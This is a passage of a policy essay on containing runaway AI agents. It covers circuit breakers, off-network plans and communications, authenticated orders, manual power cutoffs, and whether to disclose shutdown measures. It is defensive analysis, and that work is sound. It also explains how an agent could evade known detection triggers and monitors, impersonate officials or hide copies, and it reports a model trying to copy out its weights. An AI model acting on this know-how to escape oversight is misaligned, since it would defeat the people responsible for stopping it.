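The pause can help distinguish a feedback loop, which should end when the companies cut the links between the agents, from an adversary, which might try another route. If the activity stops, the evidence is weaker, because an adversary could be waiting. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets conditions for restarting an AI system that has caused losses by acting faster than its overseers could intervene. The overseers must halt it, check everything it did while they could not keep up, repair the harm, and change the design so that it cannot outpace them in the same way again. OpenAI skipped much of this when it resumed its tests in early July.

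Aviation regulators already apply different standards of evidence to grounding an aircraft and to letting it fly again. As Perez describes, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, within days of a second crash and before the cause was known. China and Europe had acted one or two days earlier. Airlines could fly the aircraft again only after November 2020, once they had made the required corrections to each one.

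Stopping first works less well when the stop itself would do serious harm. Suspending purchasing accounts for a night is a nuisance, but cutting a country's power could kill people within hours, so officials would want to know what they were facing before doing it. Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence for Class 2 measures and admits that officials may not reach it quickly.

### Automatic and human-ordered stops

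Gruetzemacher's precedents for circuit breakers include the rule that halts US stock trading when prices fall rapidly and the systems that shut down, or "trip", a nuclear reactor when a measurement passes a safety limit. Both rely on a measurable quantity and a limit set in advance, and both have a well-understood stopped state. Traders still own their shares during a halt, and reactor operators have procedures for cooling the fuel after a trip. A false alarm can be expensive because it delays trades or interrupts the electricity supply, but people know how to restart.

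An AI circuit breaker could similarly track new accounts, running copies or the data leaving a network. It could not directly measure whether an agent was hiding its aims, and an agent that knew the limit could stay just below it. The limits would also be harder to set, because companies have much less experience of how large groups of agents normally behave.

False alarms would be common even with an accurate monitor. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches it but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. Each real alarm would come with about ten false ones, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. That rate is acceptable if an alarm pauses one test for an hour, but probably not if it stops a service that hospitals use. Staff who see frequent false alarms also come to expect another one, just as workers at La Porte expected the familiar problem in the pipes.

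The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious activations of emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. On current trains, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. This avoids some dangerous stops, but it depends on passengers seeing a response. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers used the alarm but saw little sign that anyone had noticed, and about 13 of them climbed onto the track.

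Human judgement does not prevent needless or excessive stops either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued a new order with the same effect. A study that Perez cites estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs as a result. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the weakness at issue was narrow and already known, and the government published no specific finding. General access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the weakness.

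Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. This suggests that people often fail to act, but it cannot show that they act too rarely overall, because a database of harms leaves out needless stops that hurt nobody and stops that came early enough to prevent any harm from occurring.

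The best argument for automatic stops is their speed, and it is strongest where a mistaken stop is easy to reverse. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a compromise, since staff can cancel a pause but only by showing that the alarm is false. Attackers can also target automatic stops. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown, which is a good reason to investigate a stop that has no obvious cause before resetting it.

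Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. This would prevent an AI from disabling the breaker to keep running, but it would also let an attacker cause a shutdown by damaging the breaker. That risk is easy to accept for a single test environment but much more serious for national infrastructure, and Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic Class 2 measures because of the harm a false alarm would do. The exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for an emergency in which leaders can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves. If each false alarm from such a breaker caused $50 billion in damage, one every ten years would cost an average of $5 billion a year.

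## Keeping plans, communications and controls off the network

An AI system could interfere with a shutdown by damaging a circuit breaker, reading the responders' plan, forging messages between them or disabling the controls they mean to use. Several researchers have therefore proposed keeping some plans, communications and controls where no AI can reach them.

### What counts as off-network

A plan, channel or control is off-network if it has no connection to any computer the AI could reach. It is undisclosed if nobody has published it and only the people who need it know about it. It can be either one without being the other.

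| | Published | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Off-network | A manual lever described in a public safety guide | A paper plan in a safe |
| On the network | A shutdown procedure on a company's website | A confidential file on a company server |

An AI could read all about a manual lever but would still need a robot or a human helper to move it. A confidential file on a networked computer is hidden from journalists and rival companies, but an AI agent with an administrator's password could open it.

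People can easily misjudge what an AI can reach, as OpenAI did with its test machines in July 2026. Office telephones are often on the network too, because many phone systems carry calls as internet data. If somebody types a plan on a connected laptop and prints it, an agent may already have a copy.

Keeping the plan on paper would not hide it from an AI that had helped to write it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI research assistant suggests ways to make its own containment more secure, and the scientists do not always understand the principles behind its suggestions.

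### The written plan

An AI that read the response plan would learn what responders intended to cut first and could move its copies before they cut it. If it could also edit the plan, it might swap two labels in the list of which breaker feeds which machines. Responders could also lose access to the plan by shutting down the network it is stored on.

Facebook had a similar problem on October 4, 2021, without any attacker. A faulty command during maintenance disconnected its data centres from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled the internal tools that engineers would have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

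Organisations in other fields routinely keep copies of their emergency plans in more than one place. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to keep printed and offline copies of their plan for ransomware, which can lock every file on a network. NERC's standards require the companies that run North America's transmission lines to keep their latest plan for restarting the grid in both their main and backup control rooms.

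AI companies are making their own emergency plans for the worst case, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The scenarios include a rogue AI disrupting banks, telecommunications, power and water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. These exercises are not evidence that the companies store their plans off the network, because a company can rehearse such scenarios with its plan on an ordinary shared drive. The documented practice of keeping plans offline concerns ransomware and blackouts, and the case for doing the same with AI plans rests on a good analogy.

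The main drawback of paper is that it goes out of date. Suppose 2% of the entries in a plan, such as phone numbers and machine locations, change each week. After six months, about 41% of them would be wrong (1 − 0.98²⁶). Reprinting the plan every four weeks would keep the figure below about 8%, but somebody would have to replace every old copy each time.

A company could keep information that rarely changes on paper, such as who may order a stop and where the manual switches are. The list of running models and active accounts changes too quickly for paper, so staff could copy it each night to a drive that they then disconnect. They could also keep several older copies, in case an agent had altered the list before the latest copy was made.

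A paper copy of the plan is useful even when the plan is public, because an AI could not change the phone numbers printed in it.

### How responders talk to each other

An AI with access to responders' email or chat could follow the response as it happened, or send orders in an official's name. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, including the supposed chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. An AI system could impersonate officials in the same way to get a shutdown cancelled.

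Official guidance for ordinary cyberattacks already deals with eavesdropping. CISA advises ransomware victims to coordinate by phone or other separate means while they isolate machines, so that intruders reading their email do not learn of it. The older NIST guide that Gruetzemacher builds on advised response teams to prepare several ways of communicating, including in person and on paper.

Grid operators have stricter rules. NERC requires the main ones to have a backup way to talk to each other that does not use the same infrastructure as their everyday one, and to test it every month. People responding to an AI emergency would need the same separation, because a backup phone that shares the office network would fail along with it.

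The clearest proposal specifically for AI emergencies comes from the legal scholar Jon Truby. In his TIME op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, he calls for crisis communication by "authenticated, analogue methods such as radio". Governments would also register trusted senders and prepare templates for public alerts in advance, so that citizens could recognise a real warning among false ones. Truby wants the plan to apply even when officials only suspect that AI is involved, because the early signs would probably look like a generic outage.

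The crisis adviser Amanda Coleman took up the idea in *When AI becomes an emergency* after reading an article in *Time*. She tells businesses to make sure they can communicate face to face and by analogue means, because emergency broadcast systems may fail along with everything else. The officials who played RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also asked for communications they could trust.

In a later op-ed, Truby calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A single channel would make false orders easier to recognise, but an AI would have only that channel to block. Governments could name a single authority and let it send messages by several routes, such as radio, satellite phone and courier.

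### Proving who sent an order

Analogue radio has no software for an AI to alter remotely, but anyone with the right equipment can listen or transmit. A synthetic voice is as convincing over a crackling radio as on the phone, and probably more so. Listeners therefore need a way to verify who is speaking, which makes "authenticated" the more important word in Truby's phrase.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their 2025 paper for RAND, look for protections that would hold however intelligent the AI was. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. They give AIvan steadily greater powers, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and add defences in response:

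- moving the keys offline
- shielding the equipment with metal, which blocks radio signals
- using encryption designed to resist quantum computers
- using a one-time pad, a list of random digits that only Alice and Bob have

The one-time pad works by arithmetic. Suppose 7 means "shut down", 1 means "restart", and the next digit on the pad is 5. Alice adds 5 to 7, gets 12, and sends only the last digit, 2. Bob subtracts 5 from 2, adds 10 because the result is negative, and gets 7. AIvan sees the 2 but learns nothing from it, because every pad digit is equally likely. Each of the ten possible messages therefore fits equally well, and more computing power would not help. The pad must be truly random, as long as all the messages together, and never used twice.

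This protects the content of the message but does not prove who sent it. If AIvan guesses that Alice sent "shut down", it can change the 2 to a 6 on the way. Bob then subtracts 5 and gets 1, "restart", with no sign that anything is wrong.

In an emergency, responders may care more about whether an order is real than whether anyone overhears it. A printed sheet could give each possible order a random, single-use six-digit code. An AI that had never seen the sheet would have a one in a million chance of guessing the code for "restart" on the first try. If it overheard the code for "shut down", it could only repeat an order that responders had already given.

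Somebody has to deliver the sheets by hand before the emergency, so the method works only between people who planned ahead. A photograph of a sheet taken with a connected phone would put its contents on the network.

Separate channels are also slow. Reading out 1,000 network addresses for engineers to block, at ten seconds each, would take nearly three hours. An agent as fast as Palisade's could copy itself several times in that period. Voice radio works for a short order such as "disconnect the building now", but responders would have to send long lists on a drive carried by courier or over a network they still trusted.

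### Controls that software cannot override

A stop command usually passes through software, and an AI that controls that software can block the command or falsely report that it worked. A hard-wired control sends an electrical signal straight to the equipment through a dedicated circuit. A manual control needs a person to move a switch.

In a common nuclear reactor design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When a safety signal or an operator cuts the current, the rods fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The same happens if the magnets lose power. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to have this kind of default.

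Hard-wired equipment can fail too. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both automatic trip breakers failed to open after a safety signal. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The manual switch worked because it also activated a different release mechanism in the same breakers. The automatic mechanism had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed at the time because an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment. Investigators blamed poor maintenance, so a stop for AI systems would need regular, separate tests of each mechanism.

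Some safety equipment depends more on software than it appears to. In 2017, attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked the changes, but staff had left the key in the position that allowed them.

The best evidence for manual controls comes from Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers took over the computers of three electricity distributors and opened breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also flooded a call centre with calls and damaged the devices that linked substations to the control rooms. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A newer grid that depended entirely on remote control would have taken longer to restore.

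Many computer rooms already have a manual control of this kind, an emergency power-off button that lets firefighters cut electricity to the equipment, including battery power. It would be much more effective against a runaway agent than a lever at the utility's substation, because it also cuts the backup power that Colgan and colleagues warn about. However, the button stops every customer's machines in the room, and people sometimes press it by accident.

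Gruetzemacher proposes a similar control for the whole energy system. People would be able to physically shut down all large-scale power generation and distribution quickly, and no cyberattack alone could bypass this control. Robots would need periodic cryptographic permission from human-controlled infrastructure to keep working, and their hardware or firmware would enforce this. As with licensed chips, people could stop the robots by withholding the next permission. The signing key could stay off the network, but each permission would still have to reach the robots. Gruetzemacher offers both ideas as examples that experts would need to refine before anyone could install them.

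### Restarting after a stop

Gruetzemacher would also require two people to authenticate themselves physically before a power system could restart. This check is sensible for a restart because an AI would have to deceive both people. Requiring two people for a shutdown would let an AI prevent it by keeping one of them away from the switch.

Grid operators already plan for restarting without outside electricity, which they call a black start. Most large power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. Operators begin with a few plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, use them to energise a line to a larger station, and then add customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced. Crews in different places must do this in the right order, so they need the plan and a way to talk even if the ordinary network has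 no power.

NERC requires annual restoration training for the staff who run the transmission system, and at least two hours every two years for field crews with special tasks in the restoration plan. Even in an industry that takes restoration seriously, some of the people who operate the switches may rarely practise.

The same is likely to happen with off-network measures for AI, because staff have no reason to use a code sheet or a radio on a normal day. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular exercises to make sure their escalation procedures work. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills for the US government, along with a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. A useful drill would forbid email and chat and require staff to restart from the paper plan, because a drill using the usual tools would not reveal wrong phone numbers.

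### People as a way in

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, objects that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards the paper recommends. Its main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives that people carried inside.

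This is a strong objection to relying on disconnected computers, which still need updates and files from somewhere. It is weaker against a paper plan or a hard-wired switch, which need neither. An AI would then have to work through people. The commentary argues that it could, citing an experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky often won, but not always. This was a role-play between people, so it is only suggestive about AI, but it shows that knowing about the trick in advance is not a complete defence.

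Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that an AI attempting it risks detection. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a key so that nobody can use it alone. The figures below assume, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each person to allow a restart, and that each person is reachable 90% of the time.

| Who must approve a restart | Chance the AI persuades enough people | Chance enough people are reachable |
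|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10% | 90% |
| All three of three people | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any three of five people | 0.9% | 99% |

Requiring approval from any three of five people looks like the best compromise. But the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, and a single forged report that the danger had passed might convince all five. The commentary quotes the RAND paper's claim that several guards could leave the AI only a "vanishingly small chance of success", but describes this as uncertain. The claim is more plausible if the approvers check the facts separately, for instance by visiting the building, than if they all read the same screen.

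Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their argument as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They hope physical and mathematical limits would make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but they do not expect perfect containment. According to the commentary, however, strengthening infrastructure in this way could take years, which may be too long if AI advances quickly. That is a good reason to begin with measures that take days, such as printing the plan and labelling the switches.

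### Why detection has to stay connected

Responders cannot take everything off the network, because they need to see what the AI is doing there. Hugging Face relied on AI to find and reconstruct the July intrusion, and people reading printouts would have taken far longer.

A partial solution is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, for example by having a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other. Nuclear plants use data diodes to send readings out of their control systems without letting commands in. A developer could send its logs through one to a separate monitoring room, where an agent could not erase them. The agent could still write false entries, and a log might contain text meant to mislead an AI model reading it.

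Stuxnet deceived human operators by replaying recordings of normal readings while the centrifuges were breaking. A few simple instruments that no computer controls would make this kind of deception harder. An electricity meter with a dial, fitted to the cable that feeds a row of AI chips, would show whether the chips were still drawing power after a shutdown order. It would not show which program the chips were running, so responders would still need the logs for that.

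## The argument for keeping measures undisclosed

Locking a plan in a safe does nothing to hide it from an AI if the same text is on a public website. Responders who worry about this could leave their measures unpublished as well as off the network. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- An AI can learn what people publish, either from its training text or by searching the web.
- Knowing about a measure helps an AI evade it.
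- The people who need the details can have them without publication.
- What responders gain from secrecy outweighs what everyone loses in outside scrutiny.

The argument is much stronger for some information than for the rest. A company can disclose that a measure exists without disclosing the trigger that sets it off, the procedure that staff follow, or the keys and codes they use. A company that says "We can stop our agents at any time" discloses only that a measure exists. If it said "We suspend any agent that opens more than 20 accounts in an hour," it would disclose a trigger, and an agent could avoid suspension by opening only 19. Hardly anyone would publish the keys, and nobody could hide that cutting the power stops a computer, so the main disagreement is about triggers and procedures.

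### How published plans reach an AI

Developers train models on a large part of the public web, so a plan that was online when they collected the text may have left a trace in the weights, though perhaps one too faint to matter. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. One large model answered about 25% of the questions correctly when roughly ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 were. This suggests that a model is less likely to recall a shutdown procedure that appears in one obscure PDF than one that newspapers quote for weeks.

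An agent that can search the web can read a plan published that same morning, whereas a model without web access is limited to information that was public before its training data ended.

Training text can also change how a model behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Claude cheats in this way but contained no examples of how to do it. Models trained on documents saying Claude often cheats became more likely to cheat. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour, though not every effect.

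In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, and extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without eliminating them.

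Neither experiment involved a plan for stopping an AI. The earlier experiment with Claude 3 Opus came closer, because the documents described what the model's developer intended to do to it, and the model sometimes responded by trying to copy out its weights. The researchers had made up those documents and deliberately trained the model on them, so a real plan among trillions of other words could have a far smaller effect.

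These results support being careful about what people publish, but they don't clearly support silence. If text about well-behaved AIs improves behaviour, published accounts of AI systems accepting a shutdown might do some good. A policy of never discussing shutdown would remove those accounts along with the harmful material.

Developers could also publish a plan and keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training text, and the model still lacked that knowledge after considerable further training on the missing material. But it could use the information when somebody put it in the prompt, which is roughly what a web search does. Filtering also depends on every developer doing it. The files of BIG-bench, a well-known set of AI tests, include a marker as a request to developers to leave them out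 of training, but at least two leading models could later recite the marker.

The first premise is therefore largely true for any agent with a web browser. It holds less reliably for an isolated model, which may not have been trained on the plan or may reproduce it inaccurately. Much of the general information is already public, including RAND's assessment of internet shutdowns and electromagnetic pulses, so new secrecy could protect only the details of a plan.

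### What an AI gains from knowing a measure

Some measures work just as well against an opponent who knows all about them, as four examples show.

| Measure | What people can publish at little risk | What an AI could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Who may order it, and that staff can do it by hand | The time of the cut, and which buildings responders suspect |
| Detection rule | That monitoring takes place, and how often it works | The exact trigger |
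| Licensed chip | The whole design | The secret key that signs the licences |
| Program that hunts copies | Who controls it and what limits it has | The code, and the features it looks for |

Any capable model knows that cutting the power stops a computer, so it learns nothing new from a public description of the method. But an agent that knew its building was about to lose power could move to other computers before the technician arrived. Responders need to hide the target and the time for a few hours or days, which is much easier than hiding a method for years.

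The argument for secrecy is strongest for detection rules. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and criminals who know the limit make several smaller deposits instead. Congress responded by making it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. Banks must also report suspicious activity below the limit, and they may not tell the customer about the report. These confidential reports are meant to catch some of the people who know the public rule, which still catches careless people.

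AI systems can also exploit knowledge of the safeguards used on them. In *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols*, Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied untrustworthy models that know which monitor is watching them and how the safeguards work. They consider this realistic because a model might have read about its monitor in training or could look it up. Leading models with this knowledge consistently got past various monitors in two standard tests. One safeguard, which asked the model to try again after a suspicious answer, made matters worse by giving it more attempts.

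A company can still publish how well its monitor works. Axios reports that Anthropic, in a document on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, described testing its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught 8 of them every time. If it caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, it caught between 23% and 47% of all the attempts. An agent that knew only these totals would still run a considerable risk of being caught each time it misbehaved, but if it knew which 20 attacks always got through, it could use those without being caught. Anthropic therefore has good reason to publish the totals and keep the list secret.

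A well-designed chip licence can stay secure even if its designers publish everything except the key, because knowing how the chip checks a signature doesn't let anyone forge one. If the chip has a flaw, publication gives friendly experts the chance to find it before attackers do.

The case for secrecy is less clear for a program that hunts down copies of a rogue AI. An AI that had the program's code could learn what it looks for and change its copies to avoid detection. Criminals already test malicious software against commercial antivirus products before they release it. But secrecy mostly protects the program's first use, because the program has to run on the machines it searches. The rogue AI controls some of those machines and will probably have a copy of the program soon after the hunt begins.

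Revoking credentials is another measure that still works fairly well after it is disclosed. MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce, openly describes its Agent Kill Switch because customers wouldn't buy it otherwise. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent could infer from the advertisement that it should obtain credentials the operator doesn't know about, but agents have already done that without reading it.

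So the second premise is true of triggers, code and timing, and mostly false of methods that rely on physics or on a secret key.

### Who needs the details

The people who would carry out a response need to know what to do, and institutions often tell such people without telling everyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps the security plans of nuclear power plants secret from the public, but its inspectors read them, and at least every three years a mock attack force tries to defeat each plant's guards.

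Keeping a plan for containing AI secret is difficult because so many people might have to act. Colgan and colleagues' ladder involves everyone from developers to utilities, and a worldwide response would add foreign governments. Suppose each person who holds the full plan has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, perhaps by photographing a page. The plan's chance of staying secret for a year is 82% with 20 holders (0.99²⁰) and falls to 13% with 200.

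Dividing the plan among separate groups limits how much an AI could learn from any one of them. A utility crew needs to know which line to disconnect and how to recognise a genuine order, but it doesn't need the detection rules. If an AI obtained the crew's instructions, it would learn about only one building. However, each group also knows less about what the others are doing, so people may not notice that two parts of the plan conflict until they try to use them.

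Somebody also has to decide who is on the list. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for companies to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release, with a focus on cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials briefed major AI companies at a closed meeting on August 4 and did not plan to release the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected, and Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* also opposed the secrecy. The framework covers testing, not emergency shutdown, but a secret shutdown plan could leave out the same companies. One of them, like the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, might be running the agent that responders need to stop.

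Any measure that relies on bystanders also has to be at least partly public. Passengers, for example, can't press an escalator's stop button if they don't know where it is.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system apart from the key. Engineers have since applied the principle widely. One advantage is that a key is small and quick to replace, whereas a leaked design may take years to replace. Another is that outside experts can look for weaknesses in a published design before an enemy does.

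The MIFARE Classic, a chip used in London's Oyster travel card and many building passes, shows the risk of relying on secrecy. Its manufacturer kept the cipher secret, but in 2007 and 2008 researchers worked it out, partly by examining the chip under a microscope, and found that it was weak. By then the chips were in use around the world, and replacing them took years.

For AI, the principle means that responders should prefer measures that would still work if the AI had read the plan. A shutdown has a serious design fault if it depends on the AI not knowing where the off switch is, because the AI may find out by accident. This is a strong objection to using secrecy as the main protection.

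Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't show that publication is harmless, because it was about ciphers, where a designer can concentrate all the secrecy in a key. A detection rule has no separate key, since its trigger is what the opponent must not know. Designers can add something like a key, for instance by choosing at random which runs a human will review. An agent could then know the entire method and still not know whether anyone would inspect its run.

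### Swire's model of disclosure

The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) offered a more general test in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He sorts situations into four cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The examples in the table apply his model to measures against a runaway AI.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | "Public domain": data centres need electricity | "Open source": the design of a chip licence |
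| **Helps attackers a lot** | "Military": signing keys, the time of a planned cut | "Information sharing": detection rules |

In the "information sharing" case, defenders should exchange information among themselves without publishing it. Detection rules fit this case well because a rule that catches a runaway agent at one company would help every other company, but publishing it would also help the agent.

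Swire also explains why secrecy often works better for physical defences than for computers. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier, but it won't catch the rest of the army once someone shouts a warning. How long a hidden defence lasts depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how well they communicate, and whether defenders can change the defence before the next attempt.

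AI agents do well on most of these counts. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared information on a message board, so each could use what the others had learned. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden rule, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A group that size could make 300 attempts in an afternoon. A developer that relies on a hidden rule should therefore expect to change it often, and to stop a suspicious group of agents before they have made enough attempts to find it.

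Secrecy is more effective for measures that people use only once. If a government cut the power to a set of data centres a single time, the AI would have no failed attempts to learn from. Keeping the time and targets secret would therefore work well, as hiding the pit does against the first soldier in Swire's example.

### Plans that nobody outside may read

An unpublished plan can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Two departments may each expect the other to act, or the plan's writer may have misunderstood how the building's generators work. One remedy, suggested by the mock attacks on nuclear plants, is to let independent testers read the plan in confidence and try to defeat it. METR has already tested Anthropic's monitoring system in a similar way. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which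 Anthropic has since fixed.

Confidential testing finds many of the faults that publication would, but fewer people look for them, and those people are less independent. The company usually chooses the testers and sets the limits of their work, as OpenAI did for the outside investigation of the July incident. Testers who want to be hired again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

Public accountability is harder to preserve, because some measures would hurt the public. If officials have a plan to cut a region's power or close its networks, the people living there have a legitimate interest in knowing that it exists and who could order it. The United States has kept similar plans secret since the 1950s, when officials began preparing draft presidential orders for extreme emergencies, none of which have been published. Records that the Brennan Center for Justice obtained in 2022 suggest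 that at least one concerned a law allowing the president to take over or close communications facilities. Nobody outside government can check whether that order is lawful, proportionate or up to date.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the legal side and withhold part of the operational side. Citizens could read who may order a network shutdown, on what evidence, for how long, and how to appeal, without learning which cables engineers would disconnect first. An AI would gain little from the published rules. If it knew that two ministers must sign an order, it might try to deceive or discredit one of them, but it could probably guess anyway that senior officials would be involved.

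OpenAI's published 30-minute rule for severe alerts lets outsiders compare any future response with the promised time, and the company hasn't had to reveal exactly what its monitors check for. Publishing the rule does have a real drawback, because an agent that has read it knows roughly how much time it might have.

### Deterrence

Gruetzemacher argues that credible preparations for containment could have some deterrent value against an adversarial system, but they can't deter a system that doesn't know they exist.

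Armed forces face the same choice. Brendan Green and Austin Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines weapons and techniques that work only while the enemy is unaware of them. Revealing one can frighten a rival in peacetime, but it also gives the rival a reason to develop a countermeasure. Concealing it keeps the advantage for a war but gives up the peacetime political benefit. Green and Long argue that the choice depends mainly on whether the rival could counter the capability after learning of it, and on whether the state has others that could do the same job. A state risks less by revealing a capability that is hard to counter or easy to replace.

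By this reasoning, responders should publicize manual power controls, which an AI can't easily counter, and conceal detection triggers, which it can. They might also disclose one of several detection methods, since the undisclosed ones could still catch an AI that adapts to it.

The threat of shutdown deters an AI only if the AI wants something that a shutdown would take away, believes that misbehaviour will probably lead to one, and expects better treatment if it behaves. Suppose an agent faces the detection rates Anthropic published and knows only the totals. If it is caught 47% of the time, it should hold back only when its loss from being caught would be at least 1.1 times its gain from success (0.53 ÷ 0.47). At 23%, the loss would have to be more than three times the gain. Publishing a low detection rate might therefore encourage a calculating agent to misbehave, although customers and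 regulators ought to know the rate.

A threat of shutdown would probably have meant little to the agents in the July incident, except perhaps as an obstacle to passing their test. If a system did care about being shut down but expected it to happen whatever it did, announcing the measures would give it a reason to hide copies of itself early. Human opponents can usually surrender to survive, but no developer has made a comparable offer that an AI would have good grounds to believe.

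Deterrence is therefore a fairly weak reason to publish. It works better on people who might release or shelter a runaway system. A company that knows regulators can trace and switch off its machines has a clear reason to keep its agents under control, and an employee thinking of helping a runaway agent has a clear reason not to.

### What the leading developers publish

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that sets out safety practices for advanced AI, published an assessment of five leading developers. It found that few had published a containment response plan, which describes how they would shut down a model that resisted human control. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) treats this as an immediate problem for companies that buy AI agents. It advises them to ask each supplier whether it has a published plan for agents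 that exceed their permissions, how it tests the barriers between an agent and the internet, who would investigate an escape, and whether it would tell customers about an escape that did not affect them.

SecureWorld's conclusion that the industry's approach to such incidents is "largely undocumented" goes further than Guidelight's finding. Guidelight looked at what companies publish, and a company may have a detailed plan that it hasn't shared with outsiders. The leading developers do rehearse such emergencies in private.

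A developer may keep its measures undisclosed for security, a reason the argument above gives some support. It may also want to protect trade secrets, or may be revising its plan too often to publish each version. Legal liability is probably a stronger motive than either. If a company promises to stop a misbehaving model within an hour and takes six, an injured customer's lawyers will quote the promise in court. A company that has promised nothing specific is harder to hold liable, although the lawyers could argue that having no plan was itself negligent.

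Only the security reason concerns hiding information from an AI, and it applies to only some of the details. It doesn't explain why a company would decline to say that it has a plan, who is responsible for it, or when staff last practised it.

### What California requires

The most important American law on publishing this kind of information is California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework, follow it and post it on their websites. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists the subjects the framework must cover, including protecting unreleased weights from theft, using outside assessors, and "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

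The last of these comes closest to a containment plan, but its scope is narrow. An analysis by the California Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's use of deception against its developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into a few hundred companies without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the break-ins might not qualify. A developer can also describe its approach to such incidents in general terms, without explaining how it would find every copy of a model or who could order a stop.

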